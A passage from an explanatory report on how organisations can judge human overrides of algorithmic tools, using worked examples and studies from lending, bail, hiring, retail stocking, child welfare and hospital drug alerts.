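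However, 8% of 60 loans is only about five, and 5% would be three. The exact 95% interval for five bad loans out of 60 runs from about 3% to 18%, so the table can't show whether these officers chose badly. A real bank would need several hundred overrides, or several years of them, to tell. It should also compare the loans by dollar value. In the OCC's table, the gap is wider by value, with 15% of the money lent in the 625–649 band going bad, compared with 9% in the band above.

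Record-keeping can distort the comparison too. The FDIC tells examiners to check at what point a bank removes the code that marks a loan as an exception. If staff delete the code once a borrower has paid on time for a year, the loans that still carry it will be the ones with late or missed payments, and the overrides will look worse than they were.

### Overrides as a fair-lending risk

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, prohibit US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. A scorecard applies the same points to everyone, but officers may override it for some applicants and not for others in the same position. The San Francisco Fed's collection warns that inconsistent overrides in either direction may amount to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. One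 contributor, Dan Immergluck, cites Deposit Guaranty, a lender found to have favoured non-minority applicants when it overrode scores.

In ABA Risk and Compliance's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), the former Federal Reserve examiner Lynn Woosley advises lenders to test high-side and low-side overrides separately. The first lender's 720 overrides show why, if they fall on two groups of applicants like this:

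| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved despite a score below the cut-off | 210 of 3,000 (7%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Declined despite a score above it | 350 of 5,000 (7%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
| All overrides | 560 of 8,000 (7%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) |

The combined override rates for the two groups are almost equal, but officers were more than twice as likely to approve an unqualified applicant from group A as one from group B, and nearly twice as likely to reject a qualified applicant from group B as one from group A. Woosley considers rejections of qualified applicants, known as high-side overrides, especially risky when they are concentrated in a protected group, because the lender is refusing people who meet its own policy.

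These gaps are too large to be chance, but they don't prove discrimination. Applicants from group B might have scored further below the cut-off, or fewer of them might have had documents showing extra income. An analyst can compare applicants in the same score band with the same documents, but adjusting for documents can hide discrimination if officers ask only some applicants for them. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, another contributor, describes tests in which lenders shared information that could have strengthened an application less often with customers of colour.

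A low override rate doesn't rule out discrimination either. Immergluck points out that a lender can let its mortgage brokers make the exceptions, so that few or no overrides appear in its own records.

US supervisors have recently narrowed what they look for in fair-lending examinations. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator removed disparate impact from their examination manuals between July and September 2025. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Reg Report's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025) quotes the FDIC as saying it will now evaluate discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau updated its fair-lending procedures on 23 July 2026, two days after amendments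 to Regulation B took effect, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026).

Uneven overrides remain a concern under this narrower approach because they can be evidence of disparate treatment. These examiners are now less likely to question a scorecard that disadvantages a group through neutral factors, but they can still question an officer who makes exceptions mainly for white applicants.

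### Why credit examiners worry about high rates

The tools' different purposes are part of the explanation. A lender can test a scorecard against thousands of repaid and unpaid loans and choose the cut-off to produce a particular level of losses. Overrides disrupt that plan and make the scorecard's later performance harder to measure. Allegheny County's child welfare staff, by contrast, weigh allegations and immediate dangers that their tool does not consider, so a very low override rate would suggest they had stopped doing that part of their job.

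Different errors also harm different people. The bank loses money when an officer wrongly approves a loan, and enough such losses can threaten its depositors, which bank examiners exist largely to prevent. If staff wrongly accept a recommendation to refuse someone, most of the harm falls on the applicant, and the bank may never notice. People who assess oversight in public services focus more on errors that staff let through, because the person affected often has no other agency to turn to. A refused borrower can try another lender, but may pay more. Stein cites an estimate from the mortgage company Fannie Mae that up to half of borrowers with expensive subprime loans could have qualified for cheaper ones.

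Consistency matters in both settings. A bank examiner worries that each exception could treat similar applicants differently, while someone assessing a welfare or policing tool may worry that the tool itself treats a group unfairly, and may look to staff to correct it, as staff partly did in Allegheny County.

Some people who study lending also worry about low override rates. Longhofer notes that lenders may be too unwilling to reverse a refusal, because a full review takes effort or because investors may not buy a loan that the model first rejected. Stein complains that some second-review programmes merely confirm the original refusal. Both are concerned about low-side overrides, in which a lender approves someone the model rejected. A bank could meet a demand for more overrides without approving any more of these applicants, by turning away more people who passed.

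## Testing against outcomes whether the overrides were right

Expert review of records, the usual test in hospitals, shows whether other professionals consider an override reasonable. Some organisations can also check what happened next. If a loan officer approves an applicant the scorecard would have refused, and the applicant repays, the repayment is some evidence that the override was right.

Overrides are simple to check when every case has a known right answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two thirds of the overrides were mistakes. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. As a result, at least 36% of their final answers were wrong, compared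 with 25% if they had always followed the AI.

The rate at which participants overrode right advice differed significantly across the experiment's four conditions, but the rate at which they overrode wrong advice did not. So changing how a tool presents its advice could raise or lower the override rate without affecting how many of the tool's errors people catch.

### When the decision removes the outcome

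Outside the laboratory, many cases have no outcome to check. A defendant detained before trial cannot miss court, and an applicant refused a loan cannot default on it. The table below applies the results of the bail study by Angelova and colleagues to 1,000 defendants. "Misconduct" means a missed court date or a new arrest.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
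| Release | Release | 740 | About 14% |
| Release | Detain (override) | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Release (override) | 85 | About 29% |
| Detain | Detain | 75 | Unknown |

The 14% and 29% in the table follow from two figures in the study, an average misconduct rate of 15.9% among released defendants and a gap of 14.8 percentage points between the two released groups.

More than half of the overrides have no outcome. The other 85 do, but the difference between misconduct rates of 29% and 14% does not show that the judges were wrong to release these people, because the tool had already flagged them as riskier. A fairer comparison is with the 75 flagged defendants whom the judges detained. If 29% of them would also have committed misconduct, the judges chose no better than chance, whereas a rate of 60% would mean the judges were good at spotting the safer defendants.

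Missing outcomes are common in other fields. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for families they investigated. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors can observe a patient's recovery.

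If 20% of released defendants with a certain age and record committed misconduct, applying that rate to detained defendants with the same age and record, whose outcomes are missing, assumes that judges had no useful information beyond the records. But that is what the analyst is trying to test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives a range of possible answers when reviewers may have seen more than the records, and a single answer only if outcomes are missing at random among people with the same records.

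### Putting limits on the missing results

The simplest way to get such a range is to assume first that nobody whose outcome is missing would have committed misconduct, then that all of them would have. Suppose the tool had made every decision in the table. It would have released 840 defendants. The judges released 740 of them, and about 107 of those committed misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the other 100 might have done so too, so the tool's misconduct rate would have been between 13% and 25%. The judges released almost as many people and had a rate of 16%, which is inside that range, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tool would have done better or worse.

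The tool would have done worse than the judges only if more than about 27 of the 100 defendants whom judges detained against its advice would have committed misconduct if released. That is nearly twice the rate among the people whom both the tool and the judges considered safe to release. Someone who knows the court may have a view on whether the judges were that good at identifying dangerous defendants.

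Limits like these need almost no assumptions, but they can be very wide. When Angelova and colleagues applied them to individual judges, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The limits are narrower when few outcomes are missing, so they are more useful for a lender that refuses 5% of applicants than for one that refuses half.

### Judges who receive cases at random

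Angelova and colleagues got a much more precise answer by comparing judges with each other. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Each case went to whichever judge was working that shift, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so the lenient judges' cases show what happened after release to defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

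The method has four steps:

1. Take all the defendants with risk scores at or below some cut-off. For each judge, calculate the share of them that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how the whole group would have behaved if every judge had released all of them.
3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate.
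4. Compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate.

For example, suppose the misconduct rate among the people released is 12% for judges who release 80% of a group and 13% for judges who release 90%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group.

The last step separates how well judges rank defendants by risk from how strict they are. A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends, but always in order of their risk scores, overrides the tool often yet has the same misconduct rate as the tool would at that release rate. At equal release rates, judges do better or worse than the tool only if they rank defendants differently.

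By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The last figure is the least certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The study also reports that releasing everyone could have lowered the court's misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7%, but that gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the 14.7%. Both rates are also per person released, so releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 147 cases per 1,000 defendants compared with about 131 under the judges.

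The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more secure. It relies on the line staying straight up to a release rate of 100%, but for most cut-offs some judges had already released nearly everyone, so the line does not have to extend far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse. The 90% is an estimate for the group, and most individual judges' results were too imprecise to show whether that judge did better than the tool.

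An organisation can use this method only if it assigns cases at random, or close to it, and has many reviewers who differ in leniency. If a manager sends the hardest cases to the best reviewer, that reviewer will look worse than they are.

### Managers who made exceptions to a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li compared reviewers who did not receive their cases at random. They studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and 445 managers could use or ignore the rating. After the firms introduced the test, these managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants. Half of the workers in these jobs left within about 100 days, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed.

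Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one and left the better-rated one unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow hire passes over two greens, which makes two exceptions. The maximum is six, because hiring both yellows would pass over three greens for each job, so the exception rate is 33%. The average in the study was 22%, but this isn't comparable with an ordinary override rate because it counts pairs of applicants instead of decisions.

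The paper includes a simple model of why managers make exceptions. The manager's benefit from hiring someone is

(1 − k)·a + k·b,

where a is the person's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby, and k is how much the manager cares about b. A manager with good private information about a will make more exceptions, and so will a manager with a high k. The exception rate alone cannot separate the two, but the results can. If managers make exceptions mainly because they know more, those who make more exceptions should hire people who stay longer. If bias or mistaken beliefs matter more, those people should leave sooner.

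Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, after adjustment for the location, the local job market and the mix of applicants. The test lengthened job tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Nobody knows how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but the same firm hired some of them in a later month. Hoffman and colleagues compared these people with the lower-rated applicants whom managers had hired first. Applicants rated green stayed 14% longer, and those rated yellow 12% longer, than the applicants rated red who were chosen ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

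The main weakness is that the firms' data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager did not choose to make one. The result held among groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this was less likely but still possible. Managers at the same location may also have received applicants who differed in ways the ratings did not capture, a problem that the near-random assignment of judges largely avoids.

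### Following the tool in a random share of cases

An organisation that controls its own decisions can test overrides with an experiment. Reviewers decide as usual, but in a random share of the cases where they want to override the tool, the organisation follows the tool instead. The difference in average results between the cases where the override went ahead and those where it was blocked estimates the average effect of the overrides. Reviewers don't need to receive similar cases, because chance alone decides which overrides go ahead.

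*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind at a car parts retailer. A tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and the retailer's merchants could choose to keep them. The experiment covered 4,397 products and up to 2,815 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the other 85%. Outcomes were not missing in the usual sense, because a removed product earns almost nothing in that store beyond the value of its leftover stock.

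The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining products. A plausible reason is that newer products have less sales history for a tool to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful. The pattern remained when the researchers changed the assumed cost of holding stock from 25% of a product's cost to 20% or 30%.

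The retailer could have increased its profits by allowing overrides only for growing products. This would have lowered its override rate, but a general instruction to override less might have lowered the rate just as much by discouraging useful overrides along with harmful ones.

The experiment is harder to run where one of the options prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. The lender described earlier already sees whether low-side overrides repay, because it made those loans. It can't see whether its 480 high-side overrides, the applicants who passed the scorecard but whom officers declined, would have repaid. It could approve a random half of them. If 24 of those 240 loans went bad, the bad rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 15%. That is above the 5% break-even rate, so the officers would have been right on average to decline these applicants. With the earlier profit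 of $200 on a good loan and loss of $3,800 on a bad one, the lender would have lost about $48,000 on the experiment.

Some decisions are too serious to randomise. A court, for example, is unlikely to release a random half of the defendants whom a judge considers dangerous. An organisation may also have too few overrides for the experiment to be useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 15% to 10%, it needs about 680 intended overrides in each group. At 300 overrides a year, that would take more than four years.

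### Showing the recommendation in a random share of cases

A court can more easily randomise whether the judge sees the tool's recommendation, since the judge still makes every decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each of 1,891 first arrests, a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. The tool combined scores for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and recommended one of the two options.

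Randomising the display solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Consider two random groups of 1,000 people, with these invented results:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 560 | 575 |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 140 | 145 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 |

Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but per 1,000 cases, 15 more of them received a signature bond when the judge saw the recommendation, so 15 fewer received cash bail unnecessarily. Five more people committed misconduct on a signature bond. The recommendation therefore prevented a net ten errors per 1,000 cases, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown. If the court considers a missed offender four times as harmful as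 unnecessary bail, the recommendation did slightly more harm than good (20 against 15).

In the real trial, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often but did not detectably improve the decisions. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden, and the judge overrode it in 24.5% of cases when it was shown. The error rate hardly changed, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

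Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have performed alone. The trial had no group in which the tool decided, so they could only put limits on the answer, but these were narrow enough to be useful. The tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, and its overall error rate for violent crime would have been significantly higher. Eliminating overrides would therefore probably have made decisions worse.

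The method assumes that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, and that a recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. It also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit misconduct if released on a signature bond, even if they would also do so after paying bail. The analysis used interim data from one county, so it is weak evidence about judges elsewhere.

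### Outcomes recorded whatever the decision

Sometimes an organisation can choose an outcome that it can observe whatever the decision was. The trial in Larimer County could use hospital admissions because a hospital treats an injured child whether or not the child welfare agency investigated the family. A credit bureau's records may show whether a refused applicant kept up payments on other debts. A shop manager who overrides a forecast of next week's demand will soon see the actual demand, as long as the shop does not run out of stock.

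Such an outcome must still be unaffected by the decision. *Ground(less) Truth* calls a decision's influence on the outcome an intervention effect. The harm figures for VioGén had this problem, because police protection may have prevented some attacks. An applicant might have kept up payments on other debts only because the lender refused to add another. With random assignment or a randomised trial, researchers avoid this problem by comparing whole groups of cases instead of checking whether each decision turned out well.

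The wrong scores in Allegheny County made another kind of test possible. Organisations cannot plan such faults, but they should keep the data when one occurs.

### Aims that the outcome leaves out

The main objection to all of these tests is that they can count an override as a mistake when it was made for a reason other than accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of supermarket-style stock ordering in which store managers considered the cost of handling products in the store, which the ordering tool ignored. These managers would have seemed to be making mistakes if they were judged only on the tool's objective.

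The objection is weaker in the bail study than in most settings, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might have cared about some kinds of misconduct more than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each kind separately, and then with each offence weighted by its cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The researchers also checked whether judges were giving up accuracy to reduce racial disparities. About a third of judges had smaller disparities than the tool, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so this trade-off is unlikely to explain the poor results.

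Judges may still have broken the rules for humane reasons that no court record contains. If so, they failed at the task the law set them, but not necessarily because they predicted poorly. The test would be much less informative for sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims, possibly including leniency towards the young.

Hoffman and colleagues used hourly output for 62,427 workers at six of the firms in the hiring study to test whether managers accepted people who would leave sooner because those people worked faster. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, and the data rule out all but a very small benefit. Managers could still have valued something else, such as reliability or good relations with colleagues, although these workers did not work in teams.

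An organisation that has listed the acceptable reasons for overrides in advance can measure an outcome for each reason. If the overrides do worse on every outcome, it is less convincing to argue that they served some other aim. If they do worse on one outcome and better on another, the organisation has to decide how much each matters, which it cannot work out from the data.

### Whether more overrides mean worse decisions

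In the bail, hiring and stocking studies, overrides led to worse results on average, which fits the laboratory evidence described earlier. In Dane County, however, the judge did better than the tool on some measures.

Only the hiring study found that reviewers who overrode more often performed worse. In the bail study, a judge's tendency to override had no statistically significant relationship with performance, although a sample of 62 judges could be too small to detect a modest one. Better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the records.

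The better and weaker judges probably differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

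Making reviewers override less may not help either. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool more often after seeing its recommendation, but made about as many errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct rates changed little.

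Studies of departures from treatment guidelines also give mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite one that found most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat unjustified, and another that found doctors and their close relatives less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more.

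## Comparing reviewers and reading changes over time

An organisation can compare its reviewers' override rates with each other, or this year's rate with last year's. Both comparisons are easy to make because they require only the log. But reviewers with very different rates may make equally good decisions, and a rate can halve because the tool has improved or because reviewers have stopped reading the files.

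### Frequent and less frequent overriders

In their study of kidney alerts in Boston, Cho and colleagues divided the 40 prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts into the 25 who overrode most often and the other 15. They then judged a sample of overrides from each group.

| | Most frequent overriders | Less frequent overriders |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 95.0% | 78.9% |
| Overrides reviewed | 194 | 95 |
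| Overrides judged appropriate | 55 (28.4%) | 30 (31.6%) |
| Appropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 27 | 25 |
| Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 68 | 54 |

The shares of appropriate overrides are too close to tell apart. The gap is 3 percentage points with a margin of error of 11, and the true margin is wider because the second sample came from only ten people.

When two groups override alerts at different rates, they can make different numbers of mistakes even if similar shares of their overrides are inappropriate. Per 100 alerts, the frequent overriders made 16 more overrides than the others, and about 14 of those were inappropriate. If the two groups saw similar alerts, the less frequent overriders did better overall, even though any one of their overrides was about as likely to be wrong. But the alerts may have differed, because one group may have renewed more prescriptions, and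 reviewers approved far more overrides for renewals than for new drugs.

Metformin, the diabetes drug, was an exception. Reviewers approved 14 of 26 metformin overrides (54%) by physicians who overrode less often and 11 of 53 (21%) by those who overrode frequently. The difference was reversed for the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide (25% and 41%) and for nurse practitioners' metformin overrides, but neither of those gaps was statistically significant. Cho and colleagues made ten such comparisons, so there was up to a 5% chance that at least one would show a gap as convincing as the physicians' metformin gap by luck.

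More than two thirds of the 25 frequent overriders also ranked among the most frequent overriders of other types of alert, which suggests that their high rates reflect personal habit more than an unusual set of kidney patients. Cho and colleagues think that working with this small group could make prescribing safer. They also say the best override rate is uncertain, and there is no obvious target in their data, since lowering the frequent overriders' rate to 78.9% would only match that of colleagues whose overrides were also mostly inappropriate.

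### Experience and place

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared call screeners at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the county introduced its risk score and at least 300 after. Sixteen junior screeners had started after the county introduced the score. The 49 temporary workers handled about a quarter of the 28,736 referrals.

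Senior screeners chose investigation more often than other screeners at almost every score. At the average score of 13, the gap between senior and junior screeners was about 6 percentage points, after adjusting for referral details, month and supervisor. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. Each extra point on the 20-point scale raised the chance of investigation by 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior screeners.

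This fits the idea that people who learned a job without a tool rely on it less. But temporary workers followed the score no more closely than senior screeners did, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could raise the senior screeners' investigation rate even if everyone judged cases the same way.

The study doesn't show which group made better decisions, because Cheng and Chouldechova lacked good outcome data. They say they examined patterns in the decisions rather than their quality. When the software fault described earlier made scores too low, all three groups investigated the affected referrals 14 or 15 percentage points more often than correctly scored ones, with no significant difference by experience.

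Most of these referrals had no default decision to override. Staff dismissed the default in 37% of the 1,494 that did, close to the county's own figure of 39% and well above the other early estimates. Cheng and Chouldechova found no conclusive evidence that supervisors' decisions on these flags depended on the screener's experience.

Override rates can also vary by place. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976 and only later gave judges recommendations based on them. Judges then granted lenient bail more often. Albright points out that the recommendations should have changed nothing if they affected judges only by telling them about risk, since judges already had the scores.

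According to Cheng and Chouldechova's account of Albright's 2019 paper, judges in counties with a larger white population were more willing to follow recommendations to release low-risk defendants. Judges also overrode recommendations for bail without a cash payment more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Differences between counties can produce a racial gap in override rates even if every judge is even-handed. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants with a lenient recommendation. Judges in the first county override it for 20% of defendants of either race, and judges in the second county for 40%. If 10% of defendants in the first county and 50% in the second are Black, the combined override rate is 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones. To find out whether individual judges treat the two groups differently, an analyst has to compare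 defendants with the same score who appeared before the same judge.

### Telling real differences from chance

Most prescribers in the Boston study had too few alerts to be assessed individually. Those with 20 or fewer averaged about four over the three years and overrode 70% of them. A prescriber with a true override rate of 70% has a 24% chance of overriding all four alerts.

Chance also creates apparent outliers. Suppose 40 reviewers make 50 decisions each, all with a true override rate of 6%. About two will record no overrides, and about one will record seven or more, a rate of at least 14%. A manager might train the first two to be more sceptical of the tool and warn the third against ignoring it, although all 40 are equally likely to override it.

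An analyst can separate chance from real differences in three steps:

1. Calculate the spread that chance alone would produce. With an average rate r and n decisions each, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)/n), or 3.4 percentage points in this example.
2. Subtract the square of this figure from the square of the observed standard deviation. If reviewers' rates actually have a standard deviation of 5 points, the real variance is 25 − 11.3 = 13.7, which means a real standard deviation of 3.7 points.
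3. Move each reviewer's rate towards the average. The share of the observed variance that is real, here 13.7/25 or 55%, is the share of the reviewer's distance from the average to keep.

A reviewer who overrode 14% of recommendations therefore has an estimated true rate of about 10%, and one who overrode none has an estimated rate of about 3%. If each had made 500 decisions, the estimate for the first reviewer would be 13.4%. When reviewers have made different numbers of decisions, the analyst needs to calculate each estimate separately. Repeated alerts about the same patient also make the spread due to chance wider than the formula would give.

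If the result of the second step is zero or negative, chance could account for all the variation. It is also useful to check whether the reviewers with the highest rates from January to June still have high rates from July to December.

Sorting people by their override rates and comparing the top with the bottom exaggerates the difference between them. The 40 prescribers in Cho and colleagues' study had about 48 alerts each. If they had all shared the same true override rate, the group average of 90.5%, chance alone would still have produced a gap of about 7 percentage points between the 25 with the highest rates and the other 15. The observed gap was 16 points, so the two groups probably do differ, but by less than 16 points.

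Comparing the quality of two reviewers' overrides takes more data than comparing their rates. If one prescriber's overrides are appropriate 50% of the time and another's 30%, experts would have to review about 90 overrides by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few of Boston's prescribers made that many in three years, so a hospital has to pool prescribers into groups, as Cho and colleagues did, or give them all the same test cases.

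### A fall from 6% to 3%

Suppose an organisation's override rate falls from 6% to 3% in a year. Here are three things that could have happened, per 10,000 recommendations:

| What changed | Overrides | Tool's errors | Errors in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool became twice as accurate | 600 to 300 | 600 to 300 | None, before or after |
| Reviewers began to miss half the errors | 600 to 300 | 600, unchanged | 0 to 300 |
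| Reviewers stopped overriding correct recommendations | 600 to 300 | 300, unchanged | 300 to 0 |

The log would look identical in all three cases. In the first, reviewers start out faultless and final decisions stay perfect. In the second, reviewers also start out faultless, but their catch rate drops from 100% to 50% and final decisions get worse. In the third, half of the reviewers' original overrides were mistaken, and final decisions improve.

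The fall might also be chance. If the organisation made 200 decisions in each period, overrides fell from 12 to 6, a drop of 3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points. With 500 decisions in each period, the margin is 2.6 points, just small enough to rule out chance. A comparison that starts from the highest month in the log will usually show a fall.

### Explanations for a change, and how to check them

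At least seven things commonly change an override rate. Each has a check that the other explanations would not pass in the same way.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The organisation updated the tool | Run both versions on the same stored cases, and have experts judge the cases where their recommendations differ |
| It moved the cut-off | Compare override rates only in cases whose recommendation is the same under both cut-offs |
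| The cases changed | Compare rates within each type of case, or standardise them |
| Reviewers learned | See whether they make fewer false overrides but catch as many planted errors as before |
| Reviewers became fatigued | See whether they catch fewer planted errors after many recommendations, and more after a break |
| Experienced staff left | Follow only the reviewers who worked in both periods |
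| Managers pressed staff to agree | Record judgements before reviewers see the recommendation, and see whether these still differ from it as often while final decisions differ less |

The checks on turnover, cut-offs and case mix are a sensible place to start because they need only existing records. Turnover alone can halve an override rate. If half the decisions come from senior staff who override 9% of recommendations and half from junior staff who override 3%, the overall rate is 6%. If the senior staff retire and their replacements behave like the junior staff, the rate falls to 3% without anyone changing their behaviour. The Allegheny findings make this plausible wherever new staff have never done the job without the tool.

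The timing of a change in override rates also helps identify its cause. An update, a new cut-off or an instruction from management should affect all reviewers from about the same date. Learning depends more on how long each reviewer has used the tool, so it is easier to see if the analyst tracks override rates by months since each reviewer started using it instead of by calendar month.

Fatigue can raise or lower the override rate, because tired people tend to choose whatever takes the least effort. Dismissing a medication alert is usually easier than acting on it, so fatigue raises the rate. When a risk score takes effect unless someone writes a justification, accepting the score is easier, so fatigue lowers the rate.

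Pressure from managers is hard to distinguish from automation bias, since both make reviewers abandon correct first judgements. One way to separate them is to test reviewers without showing managers the individual results. Reviewers who deferred to the tool only because they feared their managers should override it more often in the test than at work, while those who trust the tool too much should override it about as often as before.

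Override rates may also change for several reasons at once. Managers often introduce a new version of a tool by telling staff how much better it is, so the update and the pressure to agree with it begin on the same day. If the organisation sends the message to everyone but first gives the new version to a random half of its teams, the difference in override rates between the halves shows the effect of the update alone.

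### Ten years of allergy alerts

The longest record of an override rate comes from two Boston hospitals. *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) reports that clinicians overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) found a similar rise for opioids alone, from 85.1% to 89.7%, while the number of opioid alerts grew from 10,500 to 55,048 a year. Earlier studies at one of the hospitals found override rates for allergy alerts of about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002.

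This looks like a typical case of alert fatigue, which Topaz and colleagues suggest as one possible cause. Two other explanations are partly testable with their figures.

A change in the mix of alerts can explain only a little of the rise in the override rate between 2004 and 2013. Opioids made up about a third of allergy alerts in the late 1990s and almost half in the ten-year study, and clinicians overrode 88.7% of opioid alerts but only about 83% of the rest. Given that gap, a rise of 20 percentage points in the opioid share between 2004 and 2013 would have added only about 1 point to the overall rate, which rose by more than 4. The rate also rose among opioid alerts themselves, which a change in the mix can't explain.

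The override rate could also have risen because repeats made up a growing share of alerts, since clinicians overrode 89.7% of repeats and 77.4% of alerts that appeared for the first time. That share would have had to grow by about 35 percentage points to explain the entire rise, but a smaller increase could explain part of it.

The higher rate for repeats is not good evidence of fatigue either. When a doctor cancels a drug because of a first warning, there may be no second order to trigger a repeat. Repeats therefore come largely from cases where someone has already decided the patient should have the drug, often because the patient has taken it safely before.

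The hospitals made only small additions to the alert rules during the study, so a major software change is unlikely to have caused the rising override rate. But neither paper reviews whether the overrides were appropriate, so it is unclear whether clinicians became less attentive or the alerts became less relevant. Although the override rate rose, clinicians also acted on more warnings, cancelling about 1,600 opioid orders after an alert in 2004 and about 5,700 in 2013.

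The 98.9% override rate in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* comes from another hospital, so it does not belong at the end of this series.

### Judges who returned to old habits

Override rates can also rise because a new tool loses its influence. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider risk assessments when setting bail. The law changed judges' decisions considerably at first, but the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

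To recognise this pattern, an organisation needs a figure from before the tool, as in Allegheny County. Suppose judges' decisions differed from what the tool would recommend in 40% of cases before its introduction, 25% just afterwards and 35% three years later. The three figures together show that the judges had returned most of the way to their original rate of disagreement. Someone with only the last two might conclude instead that judges had become more rebellious or the tool less accurate.

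A return to old habits isn't necessarily a failure of oversight. Judges may have tried the recommendations, seen the results and concluded that their own judgement was better. They may equally have stopped looking at the recommendations once the novelty wore off. As in the bail studies described earlier, only the outcomes of their decisions could show which explanation was more accurate.

### Measuring alert fatigue

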